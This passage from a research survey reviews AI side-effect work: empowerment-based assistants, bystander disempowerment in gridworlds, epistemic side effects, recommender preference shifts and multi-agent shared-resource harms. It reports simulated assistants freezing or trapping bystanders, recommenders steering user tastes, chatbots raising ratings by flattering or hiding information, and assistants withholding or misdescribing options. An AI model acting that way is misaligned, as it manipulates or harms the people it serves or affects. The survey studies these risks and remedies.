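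They also tested a helper with two simulated consumers to serve, which is rare in this research. The helper divided three types of resource between them, and each consumer wanted only two of the types. The consumers failed to get what they tried to consume 34% of the time when the helper acted at random, about 8% when it had trained on their real preferences, and 7% to 8% with the choice measures. Because the consumers wanted partly different things, the helper could often satisfy both.

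### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used neural networks to estimate effective empowerment, the version that depends on how people actually behave. One network scores how well a later state fits the present state and the actions that the person and the assistant have just taken. Another does the same without the person's action as an input. During training, both learn to give high scores to states that really followed and low scores to states drawn from elsewhere in the data. The difference between the two scores then approximates

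log [ P(later state, given the person's action) / P(later state, whatever the person does) ]

up to a constant. Suppose that a person has a 25% chance of being in the kitchen later, and that turning left now raises it to 50%. The ratio is 2, which is 1 bit. The average of this quantity is the mutual information between what the person does and what happens later, and the assistant receives it as a reward.

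Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of a person's effective empowerment can't exceed a constant multiple of the average reward they achieve. Raising empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on that average. The proof assumes that the person tends to choose better actions, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the states. Because the average is taken over all those reward functions, an assistant can raise it without helping a particular person achieve their own goals.

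In a gridworld with two movable obstacles, the new method and AvE did about equally well. With five or more, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The harder test was Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a program trained to imitate people as the human player. In the most cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the new method, 69 with a random assistant, 39 with one that inferred rewards, and 5 with AvE. The new method also scored highest in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins. No real people took part in either test. The method assumes there is a single person to empower, and Myers and colleagues warn that someone has to decide who that is.

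### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. A common complaint is that these assistants start a long suggestion well but then make a decision that belonged to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that writing predictable text gives the writer little influence over the result, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

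The method needs only a collection of existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point, uses a language model to find the longest stretch of text right after the cut whose probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch. The negative logarithm of the probability roughly estimates an upper limit on the programmer's empowerment over that stretch, so the method never measures what the programmer can do afterwards.

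In simulation, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With one small model as the assistant, this training more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best of the alternatives, which included assistants trained or limited to make short suggestions.

Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens (word fragments). Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and they later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the trained one. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and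 its suggestions were about half as long.

These figures imply that people accepted fewer suggestions in total from the assistant they preferred, roughly 17 versus 21. They may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. An untrained assistant with a lower cap might have pleased them too, but the study didn't include one. It also covered only two competition-style problems, in which nobody else depended on the code.

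### When helping the user costs a bystander

Other people usually do depend on it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that suggests a change to shared infrastructure and breaks the work of other developers. They define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a whole episode with later steps counting for less. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander compared with the reference assistant, which in the experiments acts at random.

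Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions 10 more times than the reference assistant, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits. If the other differences in its behavior restore no more than 0.6 bits, the bystander ends up with at least 0.4 bits less empowerment than under the reference assistant. The theorem is little more than this arithmetic, and experiments are needed to find out how often an assistant will choose such actions.

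Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, earn a reward of 1 for reaching it and then get a new goal somewhere else. The researchers generated 400 five-by-five layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. In every layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither assistant received a reward or penalty for what happened to the bystander. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

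| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows, where the layouts are the same for both assistants, so the difference must come from the objective. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help its user, and so less need to get in the bystander's way.

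They also looked closely at layouts with especially large losses and found a different cause at each level of ability:

- **Occupying the goal:** An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.
- **Blocking a gap:** An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. This didn't happen in every training run.
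- **Leaving someone trapped:** The bystander started out shut in a corner where the user's goal never appeared. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it had no reason to.
- **Freezing:** The assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for interference and has less to gain by stopping it.

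One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this in another 110 layouts, where agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. The joint objective weights the two equally, and the empowerment measure provides no way to judge whether that is right. The objective also requires the assistant to know what actions every bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

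### Problems with the measure

The random baseline makes these results hard to interpret. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander in the corner counts as disempowering it. An inaction baseline would not count this failure to help as a loss, because the bystander would also stay trapped if the assistant did nothing. The random assistant also has different abilities in each row of the table. In the last row it can presumably freeze the bystander too, which would lower the standard that the trained assistants have to meet.

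The definition counts any drop, however small, as disempowerment. If the rates were calculated this way, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could still, just by chance, leave them with less influence than a random assistant would in about half the layouts. The 96% rate is far above that, but most of the others aren't. The 27% and 31% rates would even suggest that an assistant maximising its user's empowerment usually left the bystander with more influence than random behaviour did. The layouts also aren't typical rooms, because the program that generates them always boxes the user in at the start. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often assistants would disempower people elsewhere.

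The bystander's empowerment is estimated over only three steps, so if the assistant closes off a passage four steps away, the estimate doesn't change unless the bystander gets closer. Franzmeyer and colleagues' corridor shows that a short horizon can be enough to turn help into obstruction. The estimate is also narrower than the definition of empowerment. It varies only the bystander's first action, has everyone move at random for the other two steps, and records only where the bystander ends up. A real bystander plans ahead and would probably change plans if an assistant kept blocking them, but the bystanders in these tests never learn to do so.

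Counting positions doesn't distinguish the goal from other squares, so losing access to the goal lowers the score no more than losing access to any other square that is equally easy to reach. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that a broader measure that included the rest of the environment would also count features nobody wants to control. An assistant could then make up for a blocked exit by providing something like a 256-colour lamp. To avoid this, Heitzig and Potham have proposed measuring power by the goals people can attain.

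## Models of AI systems that change beliefs and preferences

The measures above count an option as open if a person could take it, even if they don't know it is there. If a robot moves a key to an unexpected drawer, the key is still within reach, but someone who looks for it in the old place may give up. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) adapts the reward from *Be Considerate* to prevent some harms of this kind.

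They describe three ways an AI system can do harm by changing what someone knows or believes. It can create a false belief by stating something untrue, by doing something that people misread, or by changing the world while nobody is watching. It can cause ignorance, for example by changing a password. It can also do harm by giving someone a true belief. Suppose Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed and doesn't know that a disease is spreading there. If his assistant correctly tells him the mall is open, he may go there and catch the disease. In a 2023 talk of the same title, McIlraith argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see and respond to a broken vase but can't inspect a belief in someone else's head.

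### Valuing a state by what the person has seen

The considerate reward scores the state the robot leaves behind, but if the next person can't see everything, the state alone doesn't determine how well they can do. Someone who watched the robot move the plates will go to a different cupboard from someone who didn't. Klassen and colleagues use a value function with two inputs, V(h, s), where s is the actual state and h is everything the person has observed and done so far. The person chooses what to do based on h, and the result of each action depends on s. The rest of the formula is the expected-value version from *Be Considerate*, which averages over the value functions the person might have. To remove the reward for improvements, the designer can cap this average at its value in the starting state. Because the cap applies to the average, a gain for one possible person can offset a loss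 to another, which the earlier losses-only version did not allow.

In the experiments, a robot cooks a meal and leaves the kitchen before a person comes in. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. Each action carries a penalty of 1 for whoever takes it, and the person's reward has a weight of 4.01. The table shows how much reward the person loses because of each kind of robot's actions.

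| Experiment | Robot with no added reward | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that accounts for what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: person wants dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: person wants utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but person checks only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In A, B and C, the robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from one on the right, without knowing which the person will want. With no added reward, it leaves everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. If it assumes that the person sees everything, it leaves everything in the right-hand cupboard, which would be closest for someone who knew to look there. The robot that accounts for the person's view puts each item back where it came from, at a penalty of 4. The weight matters here because returning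 the utensils to the corner saves the person one step, and only if they want utensils. The average saving is therefore half a step, which at a weight of 1 would not justify even one extra step by the robot.

In experiment D, the kitchen floor is wet. The person can't see the water, but there is a "Wet Floor" sign in the middle of the room. The robot's quickest route knocks the sign down. This doesn't make the floor any wetter, but without the warning the person slips and loses 10. A robot that assumes the person sees everything knocks the sign down, because someone who could see the water wouldn't need it. A robot that accounts for the person's view predicts that, with the sign down, the person's observations will lead them to slip, so it goes around the sign, with a penalty of 2. Nobody gave it a rule about signs, and its calculation doesn't explicitly state what the person believes.

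In experiment E, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food without realizing it has expired, spends 3 steps on it, and loses another 5 steps by getting sick. The robot takes one step to close the door. This protects the person by keeping them ignorant, but leaves the food there for whoever opens the cupboard next.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand, so these results show only that the formula works when the robot has a good model of the person. In an earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), they suggested that the robot could build such a model by simulating the person under many possible reward functions. The robot would have to know what the person can observe and have abilities equivalent to the person's, which rules out cases like the tall robot and the short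 cook.

The formula also penalises a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward. If the person needed nothing from the cupboards, the robot could swap their contents without penalty. Someone who thinks false beliefs are bad in themselves would want to penalise them directly, which would require the robot to keep an explicit record of what people believe. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a robot planner that keeps such a record, separate from the robot's own beliefs, and can inform the person when the two differ. But it too tolerates false beliefs that are irrelevant to the task.

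### When withholding information helps

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that forbidding an AI system from ever reducing what people can see would rule out some useful help, even from an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user. In one example, a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work on this computer but has no way to tell the programmer, so the best it can do is hide the others. The paper also proves that an assistant with a free and unlimited channel to the user never needs to hide information for this reason.

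People's mistakes are another reason why giving a user less information can lead to better results. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. In a standard model of human error, people choose wrongly more often when the difference between the options is small. With the manual, the user gets an average of about 3.86. With the summary, the user knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, so the choice is always between 4 and 0, and the average result rises to about 3.93.

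An assistant may even misdescribe two options to see which one the user picks, because the choice reveals a preference that the assistant will need later. This reason no longer applies if the user can state the preference. All of these results assume that the assistant shares the user's goals. If the assistant is wrong about which versions work, the programmer cannot detect the mistake from the shortened list.

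### Penalising shifts in preferences

Changes to preferences are harder to judge than changes to beliefs, because preferences can't be tested for truth. The standard example of a system that changes preferences is a recommender system, which chooses the videos or articles a user sees. A recommender that plans ahead to maximise clicks has an incentive to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers estimate such shifts before deploying a system.

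The estimate uses records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network takes one user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. A separate formula, which the designer must assume, converts preferences into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next list. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the real choices. To test a new recommender, the program has it produce a list, draws a simulated choice from the predictions, adds both to the history and repeats.

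This predicts how preferences will change but not whether the change is bad. To judge that, Carroll and colleagues compare the change with two reference points, which they call safe shifts. These are the user's initial preferences and their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. They correspond roughly to the starting-state and inaction baselines. The penalised recommender scores the items the user chooses under the user's current, initial and natural preferences, and maximises the sum of the three scores.

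Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever was convenient. They compared recommenders that maximised the immediate score with others that planned ahead. The table shows the total scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
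| Immediate, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead scored highest under its users' current preferences, but the same items scored slightly below zero under their initial preferences. The penalty raised the scores under initial and natural preferences, as expected, because the new objective includes them. It also lowered the score under current preferences by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it could be significant for a company that depends on clicks.

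These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody could observe in real people. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the scores with the learned user model instead, the unpenalised recommender that planned ahead scored 1.28 under initial preferences and 2.05 under natural ones. Its true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. The penalised recommender still had higher estimated scores, but a designer who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that the unpenalised one served its users' original tastes, though not very well.

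### Removing the incentive

A designer who uses the penalty must decide how heavily to penalize a change in someone's tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid this by removing the agent's incentive to cause the change. They call a part of the environment delicate if its desired state is hard to specify and it is easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example.

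The method starts with a diagram of what causes what. For a recommender, two of the paths from action to reward are:

- recommendation → user's loyalty to the service → clicks
- recommendation → user's preferences → clicks

An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path runs from its action through that variable to its reward. A path-specific objective removes the path through the user's preferences. It scores each recommendation using the preferences the user would have developed after some default action, while still counting the recommendation's actual effect on the user's loyalty. The recommendation may still change the user's preferences, but the agent isn't rewarded for clicks that result from that change.

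Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective calculates rewards as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It has no reason to pull them out or to avoid knocking them in by accident.

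The path-specific objective is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation of a recommender did not meet this condition. Its users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, and accurate recommendations made them drift faster. The path-specific objective slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it.

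The designer also has to draw the right diagram, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that it is often unclear which variables and arrows the diagram of a real training setup should have. Another way to cut paths is to shorten the agent's horizon. *MONA* (2025) uses the same kind of diagram to prove that an agent has no incentive to control later states if its training rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. The agent still has an incentive to control the state its action directly leads to, because the approval depends on that state.

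### Whose preferences should count

The path-specific objective and two of the three terms in the recommender's score evaluate the AI system using preferences that it has not influenced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that this approach can also fail, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Without help, he never pursues it. An assistant that acts on his initial preferences, or on those he would have had without the assistant, pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

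Judging each step by the person's preferences at that moment has the opposite problem. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe in them, he would want to see more. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him but makes him a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. An assistant that maximizes the sum of his rewards as he experiences them will convert him if it has at least three steps.

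Carroll and colleagues treat the person's reward function as part of the state, so the AI system's actions can change it. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The formal model can't settle these cases, because the same numbers could describe a different situation, such as a man who dreads exercise at first and later wouldn't want to live without it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each.

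| Whose preferences judge the outcome | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Allows any influence that ends in approval |
| The person's at the start | Can entrench old views, or make the poet miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping them develop better ones, and can make the poet miserable |
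| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Rules out useful influence, and often everything except inaction |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

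They compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the second row, because people rate a response after reading it. Flattering the rater or hiding information can then raise the score.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is acceptable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among acceptable policies, the designer chooses one that can't be improved under one reward function without making it worse under another. This would allow a tutor whose lessons the student values both before and after taking them. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, because any conspiracy content is worse than none under his original preferences. It would also forbid the exercise, because that example has the same numbers.

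Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following this test would often mean doing nothing in practice. They argue that AI systems will influence preferences whatever designers do, so designers should limit that influence. One limit caps the total conflict over time between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps how dissatisfied the person is at the end, judged by the preferences they have by then. Bob's conversion would satisfy both limits if it were complete enough to leave him with no inner conflict or regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and only these could protect someone in Bob's position.

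Another possibility is to judge a change by how it came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for whether an AI system has distorted a user's values in a conversation. A change of view does not count as distortion if the user thought about the AI's perspective and feels that the new view is really their own, or if the change followed naturally from correcting a factual mistake. These criteria could distinguish a user who was deceived from one who found good reasons to change, even if both started with the same preferences and ended with the same new ones. But they rely partly on the user's feelings about the new view, which successful manipulation would also affect.

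*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses the same distinction for systems that learn from people's moral judgments. It suggests that later answers should count if they reflect more deliberation, and that a system should ask more questions if the person's preferences are not yet well formed. The timing of those questions could affect the answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking to an AI "thinking partner" that had no persuasive aim shifted people's priorities among their values, but the effect had faded by the next task. A system that asked right after such a conversation could therefore learn priorities the person would not hold for long.

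## Simulations of many agents whose small effects add up

The methods so far evaluate one AI system at a time. When many systems share an environment, they can also cause a joint side effect, meaning harm that several of them produce together but none would produce alone.

Suppose 100 robots draw water from a tank that holds 1,000 litres and refills by 100 litres a day. Any robot that takes more than 2 litres a day incurs a penalty, so each takes 1.9. Together they take 190 litres a day, and the tank runs dry on the twelfth day, although no robot has incurred a penalty. Comparing each robot with an inaction baseline hardly helps, because the tank would have lasted only about six hours longer if one robot had taken nothing.

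The inaction baseline can instead overcount side effects, as in a corridor where people can get past one robot but not two. When both robots are inside, removing either one would let people through, so the baseline attributes the whole blockage to each robot. If the blockage should carry a total penalty of 10, each robot receives a penalty of 10, for a total of 20.

### Dividing a joint penalty

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) proposes RECON, a method that splits one joint penalty among cooperative robots whose tasks don't depend on one another, such as warehouse robots that each move their own shelves. First, each robot plans the best way to do its task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for the robots' combined behaviour, using a harm model that comes from its designer or from human feedback. The robots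 have no information about the harm except the penalty. The monitor assigns each robot a share of the penalty, and the robots plan again.

A robot's new plan is the one with the lowest side-effect penalty among the plans that are best for its task. The designer can also allow some slack, an amount of task performance that the robot may give up to reduce harm. The robot never gives up more than the slack, however great the harm, whereas under an ordinary impact penalty enough harm will always outweigh the task. For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues, who describe a single-robot version, consider the approach unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

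To calculate blame, the monitor compares the current penalty with the lowest one that a robot could have brought about by itself. It varies only features that affect the harm and that the robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

score = ½ × (maximum penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty this robot could have brought about)

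blame = current penalty × this robot's score ÷ sum of all robots' scores

Suppose the current and maximum penalties are both 10. Robot A could have cut the penalty to 0, and robot B could not have changed it. A's score is ½ × (10 + 10 − 0) = 10, and B's is ½ × (10 + 10 − 10) = 5. A's blame is therefore about 6.7 and B's about 3.3, so B is blamed for a third of a penalty it could not prevent.

Adding the maximum penalty keeps every score positive, but it also means that a robot that could have prevented all the harm never pays more than twice as much as a helpless one. If nine helpless robots join A, A's blame falls to 1.8 and the other nine pay 8.2 between them. Because the task comes first, this can't make a helpless robot abandon its work, but it can steer the robot away from places where its presence made no difference. The formula does fix the double counting in the corridor, where each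 robot could have prevented the blockage and so pays 5. (The Shapley value, a better-known way to divide credit, takes too long to compute for hundreds of robots.)

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots handling food near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots taking large shelves through corridors that people use. In each setting, the half of the robots assigned the most blame replanned. RECON resulted in a lower joint penalty than the alternatives, which included a version of the considerate reward from *Be Considerate*. But RECON was slower, taking 205 minutes with 100 robots in the kitchen, compared with 121 for the considerate reward.

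The penalty in these simulations grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so each extra robot adds less than the one before. With the formula's constants set to 1, the first robot adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the eleventh 0.09. In the two-robot corridor, by contrast, the harm occurs only once the second robot is involved. The simulations are therefore more informative about dividing up a harm that each robot adds to than about harm that no robot would cause alone.

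Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran the underwater task with two small wheeled robots on an indoor course where some side effects were unavoidable. They compared how often the robots entered states with side effects:

- **RECON, extended to predict penalties in new situations:** 10.3%
- **Difference reward, another way to divide credit:** 38.9%
- **No attempt to avoid side effects:** 40.3%
- **Considerate reward:** 46.8%

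The considerate reward did worse than doing nothing about side effects, but this is weak evidence about the original method. *Be Considerate* uses the other agents' own value functions, whereas the adapted version penalizes each robot by the part of the penalty that the blame formula assigns to the others. In the example above, it would penalize A by 3.3 and B by 6.7, so A, which could prevent the harm, would have the weaker reason to do so.

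An earlier method, from *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024), has neighbouring robots coordinate directly. Each robot discards the actions that would hurt its own task too much and shares the rest with its neighbours. Together they choose the combination with the lowest penalty. In one test, painting robots incur a penalty of 5 if more than one enters a narrow corridor, or 10 if a person is nearby. In another, neighbouring robots make a loud noise if they push boxes at the same time.

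The largest reduction in side effects was 90%, with seven box-pushing robots. Those robots used an average of 35.9% of their slack, whereas groups of four to six used less than 8%. Choudhury and colleagues assume that harm is immediate, is never catastrophic and involves only a few robots at a time. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that this kind of coordination becomes intractable in large groups.

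### Charging learners for harm to others

When agents learn to maximise their own rewards, a designer can change those rewards with a toll on harm or a subsidy for avoiding it. In a simulation from Helou (2026), *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, an agent could travel to a goal by a fast action that polluted heavily, a slow one that polluted less, or a detour that reduced pollution. When the agent was rewarded only for arriving quickly, it mostly chose the fast action. When a second party paid it a fixed subsidy for the detour, it took the detour more often, pollution fell, and the two parties' combined reward rose.

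Helou also proves that the second party can learn what to pay. If the fast action is worth 10 to the agent and the detour 7, a payment of just over 3 is enough, and the second party can find that figure by making trial offers. The proof assumes that the agent judges each offer on its merits instead of holding out for a better one. The simulation has only one polluter, so it doesn't test whether a subsidy works when thousands of agents each pollute a little.

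In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. Of the 640, 448 produce a resource that all agents consume, and each agent learns whether to stay or move to a neighbouring patch. An agent that joins a patch reduces each occupant's reward by only 0.05 per unit of time, when a typical agent receives about 3.4. But if the patch already holds ten agents, their combined loss is 0.5, and this loss does not affect the newcomer's own reward.

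The producers learned to gather where the resource was plentiful. When both types of agent learned at the same rate, their total welfare was 1977, compared with 2199 when everyone moved at random. Almost all of the loss came from crowding. Zhang and Zhao then trained the agents with a toll equal to the loss each caused others by crowding, and total welfare rose to 2203. When only the producers learned, the toll raised welfare from 1759 to 2038, which recovered 63% of the loss relative to random movement. In one of the worst cases, welfare rose from 781 to 1617.

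The toll therefore undid harm from learning, but at best it brought the population back to about the level of random movement. It also relied on an exact figure, the same for everyone, for the harm of one more neighbour. Outside a simulation, someone would have to estimate that figure, and some people mind crowds more than others.

A designer may instead know the limit that the group must respect but not who should cut back. The usual method penalizes every agent equally and raises the penalty until the group's total is within the limit. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, keep the common penalty but learn what share of it each agent should bear. Their program trains the agents briefly under a trial division, then adjusts the shares in whichever direction raises the sum of the agents' original rewards. They tested this on buildings that share a power grid, products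 that share warehouse capacity, agents that harvest a common resource, and self-driving cars.

| Task | Agents | Total reward, equal shares | Total reward, learned shares | Shared cost, equal and learned | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 3 | −16,870 | −14,510 | 28.4, 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Warehouses | 400 | −596 million | −591 million | 21.5 million, 21.3 million | 20.4 million |
| Harvest | 7 | 42.7 | 50.3 | 33.2, 36.8 | 68 |
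| Driving | 4 | 49.7 | 64.3 | 1.02, 0.89 | 1.00 |

(The warehouses also had a second limit, which both methods met.)

Two of the buildings were too cold and one was often too warm. The program gave the cold buildings shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and the warm one 0.218. The cold buildings then used less cooling, which saved electricity and made them more comfortable. In Harvest, by contrast, the agents gained partly by using more of the shared allowance.

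These results are fragile. Most come from three training runs per method, and in the building task, three of the six other settings that Cao and colleagues tried did worse than equal shares. Unlike RECON, the method aims to put the burden on whoever can adapt with the least loss to the total, even if someone else caused more of the problem.

Penalties for harming others can also change how language models behave. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested such a penalty on agents that do favours for other teams. With the penalty, 24.1% of the favours that could harm an absent team did harm one, down from 43.9%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%.

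### Language models that share a resource

Many tests of language models with a shared resource use GovSim, a fishing simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time, but if each tries to take 12, it is empty in the third month.

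Most groups in the original study failed to preserve the fish. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents that first reasoned about how their roles and tasks overlapped each took 10 tons, though none had proposed that amount. A single agent can undo such restraint. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that one agent trained to be antisocial kept every group from lasting 12 months, although the other four could sustain the lake by themselves. Groups that preserve the fish may still divide them unfairly. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simpler learning agents rewarded for the group's total catch sustained the lake for all 12 months but split the fish unequally.

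Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point at which a shared energy reserve starts to be depleted. Four copies of one language model each manage a household that needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh of surplus by day. They can draw the missing 2.75 kWh from the reserve, which renews fastest when half full. Each agent is told to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use can reduce later capacity for everyone. The agents can't communicate.

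Across 180 runs with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, the agents preserved the reserve as long as its peak renewal was at least 11 kWh, their combined shortfall. When renewal peaked at 10 kWh, all three models ran the reserve down, although the gap would have closed if each household had gone without just 0.25 kWh a night. When renewal peaked at 9.17 kWh, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

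Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the language models depleted the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested households would do. Those that discounted each later round by 5% preserved the reserve, while those that discounted by 10% depleted it about as much as the language models did. Models that planned further ahead might have avoided the harm without caring about one another.

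Competition adds to the problem in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three language models to write strategies for sharing a resource, some with a selfish aim and some with a collective one. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and aim earned more. The users ended up with 91% of the best possible total in groups of 4, but only 15% in groups of 64. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained users, who do well and attract imitators, but this is much rarer in large groups.

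Agents in this game are anonymous, can't communicate, and can choose only restraint or intensive use. The situation is still realistic, and Willis and colleagues cite the programs that collect training data for language models, which competed to download from small code-hosting sites and took some of them offline.

### Who could act as the monitor

A monitor like RECON's must observe every agent and be able to make them all replan. It also needs a measure of how harmful each combination of actions would be, including combinations that haven't happened. A warehouse company that owns all its robots could do this. A grid operator can measure a district's total demand and charge for it, and Helou suggests that platforms, insurers and regulators could pay subsidies.

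The task is harder when the agents have different owners. The provider of an online service can see how heavily AI assistants use it, but not how urgent each request is or how much a delay would hurt each user. It can slow everyone down equally, but Cao and colleagues were trying to improve on that kind of equal division. If the harm falls on people outside the service, the provider may have no reason to act, and a regulator would need data from many companies.

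The agents could also govern themselves. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), fishing agents can file reports, and each agent can see which others are banned. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write laws as computer code and vote on them after seeing a summary and a forecast of the effects. Such arrangements could reduce the need for a central monitor, but people who don't take part have no vote.

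### Gradual disempowerment

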